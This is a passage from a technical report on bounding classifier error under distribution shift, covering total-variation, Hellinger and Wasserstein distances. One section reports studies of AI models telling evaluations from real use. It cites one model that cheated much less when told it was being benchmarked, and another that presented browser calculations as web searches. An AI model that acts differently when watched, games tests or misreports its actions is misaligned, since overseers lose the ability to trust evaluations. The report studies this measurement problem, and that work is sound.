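In some of these settings, Ben-David and Urner also found methods that need barely more data than the minimum. Most of the data can be unlabelled target records, which are often easy to get, and the number of labelled source records needed then depends only on the complexity of the class. *Domain adaptation* (2012) considers when a larger source sample can replace a target sample. The assumptions that permit this replacement are not always enough if the learner must output a classifier from a predefined class, and the learner then needs target data.

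Many source tasks do not remove the difficulty. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2022), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Multitask Learning*, consider tasks that all have the same best classifier and so seem ideal for pooling. Someone who knew how the tasks relate to the target could learn faster as the number of tasks grew. But with a fixed number of records per task, no algorithm without this knowledge can guarantee such an improvement. Ranking the tasks by closeness to the target is nearly enough to restore the improvement, though the best choice may still leave some tasks out. For an unseen target with no records, this ranking has to come from outside knowledge.

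### Extrapolating from the differences between sources

A neighbourhood allows a shift of size ε in every direction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2021) instead assumes that the target differs from the sources in the same ways that the sources differ from one another, though perhaps by more.

Like the bounds for mixtures of sources, the method relies on the linearity of a fixed classifier's error. Extrapolation keeps the total weight at one, as in a mixture, but allows some negative weights. For example, giving hospital 1 a weight of 1.25, hospital 2 a weight of zero and hospital 3 a weight of −0.25 produces the target distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). This target is outside the set of mixtures, but the source errors still determine the classifier's error on it. In the earlier case where the shares describe patient types and only type 1 needs the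 drug, prescribing to everybody has an error of 0.4 at hospital 1 and 0.8 at hospital 3, so its error at the target is 1.25 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.3.

If a classifier has the same error at every source, it has that error at every such combination, because the weights add up to one. One version of the method therefore adds the variance of the source errors to the training loss, to encourage errors that are equal as well as low.

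Krueger and colleagues tested the variance penalty on coloured handwritten digits with two sources. Colour predicted the label with 90% accuracy at one source and 80% at the other, but only 10% at the target. Shape predicted it with at most 75% accuracy everywhere, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Ordinary training relied on colour and reached about 17% accuracy at the target. Penalising the variance raised this to about 69%, close to the 75% limit for shape.

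The target in this test is a combination of the two sources with weights of −7 and 8. These large weights magnify mistakes in the measured errors, so if each source error is off by one percentage point, the extrapolated error can be off by 15 points. Sources that differ more need smaller weights to reach the same target, so spread among the sources can make extrapolation more reliable even though it makes a single pooled prediction worse.

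Extrapolation fails when the target differs from the sources in a way that the sources don't differ from each other. Suppose the only sources are hospitals 2 and 3, each with 20% type 1 patients. A classifier that never prescribes the drug has a 20% error at both, so the variance penalty is zero, but its error at hospital 1 is 60%. Hospitals 2 and 3 differ only in their shares of types 2 and 3, so no combination of them changes the share of type 1.

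*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) found the same weakness in a broader analysis covering risk extrapolation and related methods. In its linear model, success can require more source tasks than there are dimensions of unreliable features. In its nonlinear model, these methods can fail badly unless the target resembles the training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) used seven datasets to compare methods for generalising to new tasks, with every method tuned under the same conditions. None beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.

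## How can the neighbourhood size be known, and when does another distance serve better?

Every guarantee for an unseen task depends on ε. Records from the target can prove that ε is larger than assumed, but they rarely prove that it is small. Without target records, the analyst has to assume a value or infer one from how far earlier tasks were from the source tasks.

### What a classifier can prove

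Suppose an analyst has records from hospital 1 and from a new hospital, and trains a classifier to guess which hospital a record came from. On records it did not train on, it is right about 80% of the new hospital's records and 70% of hospital 1's. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 75%. Since no classifier can have a balanced accuracy above (1 + TV)/2, the distance is at least 0.5. In general, a classifier with balanced accuracy a shows that

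TV ≥ 2a − 1.

With 1,000 test records from each hospital, allowing for sampling error lowers the limit to about 0.47 at 95% confidence.

With several sources, the analyst needs to compare the target with each one separately, because ε refers to the target's distance from the nearest source. A classifier that separates the target from the pooled data shows only that the target is far from the barycentre. Hospital 1, for example, is 4/15 from the barycentre, although its distance from the nearest source is zero.

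A classifier's failure to tell two distributions apart does not put an upper limit on the total-variation distance between them. Suppose two symptoms each affect half of the patients at both hospitals, but they always occur together at one hospital and never occur together at the other. A classifier that looks at only one symptom identifies a patient's hospital with a balanced accuracy of 50%, even though the distance is 1.

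### How many records an upper limit takes

If there are finitely many outcomes, the analyst can estimate each distribution by counting. Farokhi uses a theorem that says how many records this takes. With m possible outcomes, the observed shares are within total-variation distance η of the true distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of records is at least

max(m, 2 ln(2/δ)) / η².

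The table applies this to η = 0.05 and 95% confidence.

| Possible outcomes | Sufficient number of records |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2,952 |
| 1,024 (ten yes-or-no measurements) | 409,600 |
| 1,048,576 (twenty yes-or-no measurements) | about 419 million |

If the analyst does this at both hospitals, the measured distance is within 0.1 of the true one with probability at least 90%. With too few records, the measured distance tends to be too high. For example, when patient descriptions vary widely, small samples from two identical hospitals may share none, so the measured distance is 1 although the true distance is 0.

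Continuous data make this problem permanent, because two samples of exact measurements almost never share a value. No method can solve it without further assumptions. Suppose a measurement at hospital 1 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Divide this range into a billion cells, and let the new hospital's measurements fall evenly on a random half of them. The distance between the hospitals is then ½. But a thousand records from the new hospital look just like a thousand from hospital 1 unless two of them land in the same cell, which has only about a 0.1% chance of happening. If the new hospital uses a smaller share of even finer cells, the distance can be arbitrarily close to 1 and just as hard to detect.

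An upper limit for continuous data therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the distributions, for example that both are normal or that their densities change slowly. Grouping the measurements into ranges makes the number of outcomes finite, but it can hide differences within a range, so the distance between the grouped distributions is another lower limit.

Noise added to the records also hides differences. Suppose both hospitals protect privacy by replacing half of their records, chosen at random, with outcomes drawn from the same fixed distribution. This halves the distance between them, so a measured distance of 0.05 means a true distance of 0.10. Farokhi's method corrects for noise of a known kind by considering every distribution that would look like the observed data once the noise was added. This neighbourhood shrinks to the true distribution as records accumulate, provided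 the noise leaves enough of the original information. More source records cannot shrink ε in the same way, because ε measures how much the target differs from the source.

### From Kullback–Leibler divergence to total variation

Sometimes the Kullback–Leibler divergence is easier to calculate than the total-variation distance, for example when the analyst has a formula for both distributions. Two inequalities then give an upper limit on the distance:

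TV ≤ √(KL/2) (Pinsker's inequality)

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)) (the Bretagnolle–Huber bound)

The divergence from the target (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to hospital 1 is 0.0386. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to 0.14, and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound limits it to 0.19. The true distance is 0.10.

Pinsker's inequality is tighter than the Bretagnolle–Huber bound for divergences below about 1.6, but its limit reaches 1 at a divergence of 2 and is uninformative beyond that. In one of Sloman and colleagues' regression experiments, the divergence was about 3.8, so Pinsker's inequality gave an impossible distance of 1.38, whereas the Bretagnolle–Huber bound gives 0.99.

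The divergence from the target to the source is infinite if the target includes outcomes that cannot occur in the source. The analyst can then try the divergence in the other direction, because total-variation distance is symmetric.

### Setting ε from past tasks

When there are no records from the target, an analyst may be able to estimate from past tasks how far new tasks usually lie from earlier ones. The analyst can fix a reference set of source tasks and measure the distance from each of n other tasks to the nearest task in the set. These n tasks must be held out of the reference set, since otherwise their distances would all be zero.

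Suppose the next task is exchangeable with the n held-out tasks, meaning that the n + 1 tasks were equally likely to arrive in any order. Then each task has the same chance of being farther from the reference set than all the others. At most one task can be farthest, so the chance that the next task is farthest is at most 1/(n + 1), or 5% with 19 held-out tasks.

For example, if the reference set is the three hospitals of the running example, and the farthest of 19 held-out hospitals is 0.1 from its nearest reference hospital, the analyst can set ε = 0.1. A perfect pooling learner's error at the next hospital is then at most 4/15 + 0.1 ≈ 0.37, unless that hospital is farther from its nearest reference hospital than all 19 were.

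The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 hospitals the analyst might have drawn. A particular set may happen to contain only hospitals close to the references. If the hospitals are independent draws, the analyst can be 95% confident only that fewer than 15% of later hospitals lie farther away. Lowering that share to 5% takes 59 held-out hospitals.

The method can cover tasks outside the source task distribution if the held-out tasks are outside it too. If the reference hospitals are all in one country and the 19 held-out hospitals are abroad, the result applies to the next hospital abroad, as long as it is exchangeable with those 19. It doesn't apply to a hospital that joins because it is unusual.

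The analyst must also have the true distances or upper bounds on them. With only the lower bounds that a classifier provides, the analyst can use the same argument to predict how well such a classifier will separate the next task, but not how far away that task is.

If the predictor's error can be measured on the held-out tasks, the argument applies directly to those errors. The next task's error then exceeds the largest of 19 errors with probability at most 5%, with no added terms for B, C or the radius. Estimating ε is more useful when the predictor will change later, because the same distances apply to every predictor trained on the reference tasks.

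### Reporting the largest tolerable ε

An analyst who cannot defend any value of ε can report the largest one at which a claim still holds. If a classifier has 5% error at the source and a hospital can accept 12%, the guarantee holds up to ε = 0.07. For a perfect pooling learner with a radius of 4/15, epistemic error is guaranteed to stay below 0.40 for any ε below 0.133.

This leaves the judgement to the people who know the new hospital, who may be able to say whether 7% of its patients could plausibly differ from those at the source. They can also use a classifier to look for evidence that the difference is larger. If it shows that the hospitals are at least 0.2 apart in total variation, the guarantee for ε = 0.07 does not apply. The error may still be below 12%, since most shifts do less harm than the worst one.

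### Can an AI system tell a test from real use?

Companies test AI systems before release to predict how the systems will behave afterwards. The tests are the source tasks, real use is the target, and a record is a transcript of the system's work. If the system can distinguish test transcripts from real ones, its balanced accuracy gives a lower bound on the total-variation distance between the two distributions of transcripts.

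Researchers often report this ability as an AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To convert it, note that when the distance is t, the share of tests that a detector flags can exceed the share of real transcripts it flags by at most t. This limits the AUROC to 1 − (1 − t)²/2, so

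t ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. They compare this with a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which found an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools).

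*ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns existing transcripts into shutdown tests, averaged the scores of two AI judges to distinguish the tests from real transcripts. At the chosen threshold, the judges correctly classified 90.0% of tests and 91.8% of real transcripts. The threshold was chosen on these same transcripts, so accuracy on new ones may be slightly lower.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports the clearest separation between tests and real use, based on traffic from the company's own products. Their detector, GPT-5.2, flagged between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts in each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Often the format made the tests recognisable, for example when they contained exam-style questions.

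| Comparison | Result | Lower limit on distance |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 12 models | AUROC 0.76–0.89 | 0.31–0.53 |
| Needham and colleagues, agents | AUROC up to 0.95 | 0.68 |
| *ShutdownMod* | balanced accuracy 90.9% | 0.82 |
| Williams and colleagues, traditional tests | 98.9–100% against 5.38% flagged | 0.94 |
| Williams and colleagues, simulated use | 5.12% against 5.38% flagged | 0.003 |

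Only the fourth row, the comparison with traditional tests, gives a lower limit on ε itself, because it covers each group of tests separately, including the nearest. The first three rows pool many kinds of test, some of which may be closer to real use than the average.

The figures also depend on which transcripts the researchers collected. Li and colleagues used public sources, which may not match any company's traffic. All the judges in their study rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use than conversations with other models. A detector can therefore rely partly on which model wrote a transcript, which would not help if the same model had written both the tests and the real conversations. Asking a model directly may make it more likely to label a transcript a test, and its answers might also conceal what it detected. Both problems affect measurements of awareness,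 but neither can make the lower limit on distance too high, since any method of separating the transcripts is enough to establish that limit.

### Simulated deployment

The last row of the table describes a different kind of test, in which Williams and colleagues took the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response. The detector flagged almost the same share of these simulations as of real conversations, which is consistent with a small ε but cannot prove one.

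Even a tiny distance can allow a large relative error in the predicted rate of rare misbehaviour. The simulations predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser as a calculator and present this as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. In absolute terms the gap is only about 0.0003, so an ε of 0.001 would permit it. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that if the environments had matched exactly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

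Conversations closer to the target gave better predictions. Across three models, predictions were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average when based on recent OpenAI traffic, and by a factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools and asked a second model to pick the real transcript from each pair. The second model was right 88.4% of the time against the basic simulator, so the average distance between real and simulated endings is at least 0.52. When the simulator also had the original transcript, the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, accuracy fell to 50.5%. A stronger detector might still find differences.

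A company could also set ε from its past releases, but it would need many of them. Williams and colleagues studied four deployments. Even with a measured shift for each, the next shift could exceed all four with probability up to 1/5.

### What recognition implies about behaviour

At a distance of 0.94, the basic bound is useless. If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tests, the bound guarantees only that it misbehaves in at most 94.1% of real conversations. But the distance reflects the event that best separates tests from real use, which may involve only the format, so the rate of misbehaviour could be the same in both.

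The effect of recognising a test on a model's behaviour varies. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests overstated the risk. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true objective changed their success rate substantially, and a false objective changed it in the opposite direction.

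A small experiment with Anthropic's models, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), found a stronger effect. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

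Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. In 43% of audit transcripts for the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this figure does not show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

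A model that never mentions being tested may still distinguish tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched the internal activations of six open models for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. In every model, the best layer gave an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. A developer who looks only for signs of awareness in the responses will therefore underestimate how distinguishable the tests are.

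### When small differences add up

Total-variation distance counts how many records change and ignores how far they move. Suppose one hospital records stays in whole days, and a new hospital adds 0.1 days to every stay for paperwork. No stay at the new hospital matches any value at the old one, so the distance is 1.

The same problem occurs with images, even when the values overlap. Suppose an image has about 150,000 independent pixel values that follow normal distributions, and a new camera brightens each by 1% of a standard deviation. The distance is 0.004 for one pixel but 0.95 for the whole image. Pixels in real images are not independent, so the figure would differ, but an invisible change may still produce a distance close to 1.

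Long sequences accumulate distance in the same way. If each step of a process has distance ε, the best coupling makes both versions of that step agree with probability 1 − ε. When the steps are independent, all T of them agree with probability (1 − ε)^T, so the distance between complete sequences is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

For ε = 0.01 and 500 steps, this is 0.99. Keeping it below 0.05 would require a distance of at most about 0.0001 at each step.

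The worst case occurs when something that never happens at the source happens in 1% of steps at the target, because a single occurrence identifies the target. A change in the frequency of outcomes that already occur at the source adds up more slowly. The Hellinger distance H distinguishes these two cases. Its square is 1 − Σ √(p(x)q(x)), and if the steps are independent, 1 − H² for the whole sequence is the product of its values at each step. The total-variation distance over the sequence is at most H√(2 − H²), where H is the Hellinger distance for the whole sequence.

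| | New outcome in 1% of steps | Coin changes from 50% to 51% heads |
|---|---|---|
| Total-variation distance, one step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Squared Hellinger distance, one step | 0.0050 | 0.00005 |
| Total-variation distance, 500 steps | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Upper limit from Hellinger distance, 500 steps | 0.997 | 0.22 |

For long sequences, an analyst who expects only small changes in frequency should therefore state the per-step assumption in Hellinger distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also works, because it adds up over independent steps. For the coin it is 0.0002 per step and 0.1 over 500 steps, and Pinsker's inequality again gives a total-variation bound of 0.22.

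### Comparing the alternatives

| Distance | What counts as a small change | Estimating it from samples | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Few records change, by any amount | Feasible with few outcomes; continuous data need assumptions | The average of a loss between 0 and M rises by at most M × distance |
| Hellinger | Probabilities change little relative to their size | About as hard as total variation | Tighter limits for rare failures and long sequences |
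| Wasserstein | Records move a short way on average | Easy for one measurement, hard for many | An average loss rises by at most L × distance, if the loss changes by at most L per unit |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | Most records move a short way and a few change arbitrarily | Easy for one measurement, hard for many | A limit on error rates that counts near misses at the source as errors |
| Classifier-based | The chosen classifiers cannot separate the data | Feasible if the class of classifiers is limited | A limit on error, with an assumption about the labels |

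Hellinger distance helps with rare failures because making a rare event much more common requires a larger shift in this distance. Suppose a classifier fails on 0.1% of source cases and the Hellinger distance between source and target is 0.01. The formula that Weber and colleagues used for certifying image classifiers limits the target failure rate to 0.21%, whereas converting to total variation first would give a limit of 1.5%. However, such a small Hellinger distance is difficult to justify.

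The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance, over all couplings, that records have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Adding 0.1 days to every stay gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 days. If 1% of patients stay 100 days longer, the Wasserstein distance is one day, while the total-variation distance is at most 0.01. At a cost of €1,000 per day, the average cost rises by €100 in the first case and €1,000 in the second, so the Wasserstein distance ranks these two shifts correctly. It also gives a finite guarantee when costs have no upper limit.

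A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a small change in error rate, because a tiny shift can move many records across a threshold. If many stays last exactly five days, adding 0.1 days to each sharply increases the share that last more than five.

It also requires a meaningful distance between records. Farokhi points out that total variation is the special case where all distinct records are equally far apart, and that for categories any other choice of distances may be artificial. For example, it is not clear whether a transfer is closer to a short stay or a long one.

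When each record has a single measurement, the analyst can estimate the Wasserstein distance by sorting two samples of equal size and averaging the gaps between records of the same rank. The number of records needed grows steeply with the number of measurements. With ten measurements, halving the error typically takes about a thousand times as many records. Even so, Kuhn and colleagues describe transport distances such as Wasserstein as the basis for extending neighbourhood methods to continuous data. In 2025, Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the Wasserstein distance between conformal scores instead of whole records.

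The Lévy–Prokhorov distance allows both kinds of change. It is the smallest r for which some coupling keeps the two records within r of each other, except with probability r. A more flexible version uses separate numbers, δ for how far most records may move and ρ for the share that may change arbitrarily. With δ = 0.1 days and ρ = 0.01, it covers both the paperwork delay and the 1% of very long stays. If 20% of source stays last more than five days and another 10% last exactly five, at most 20% + 10% + 1% = 31% of target stays last more than five days. The guarantee is useful when few source records lie close to the threshold.

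Classifier-based distances, such as the H-divergence, avoid most of the estimation problem by ignoring differences that the chosen classifiers cannot detect. Using them requires assuming that the ignored differences don't matter, and bounds of this kind sometimes failed in Mishra and Liu's experiments.

Most of these distances can also handle several sources. Sloman and colleagues chose total variation partly because it compares the probabilities of individual outcomes and also measures the largest change in the average of a bounded function. But the bound B + C + radius + ε needs only the triangle inequality, which the Wasserstein, Hellinger and standard Lévy–Prokhorov distances also satisfy. The radius never exceeds the diameter under any of them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the analyst has to convert it first.

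For example, suppose three hospitals have the same patients, but their blood-pressure monitors read 0, 1 and 2 units too high. The pooled data have a Wasserstein radius of 1 unit. A fourth monitor that reads 2.5 units too high is 0.5 units from its nearest source, so a learner that fits the pooled data perfectly has a Wasserstein error of at most 1.5 units on it. The error is exactly 1.5 units, because the pooled readings average 1 unit too high and the fourth monitor reads 2.5 units too high.
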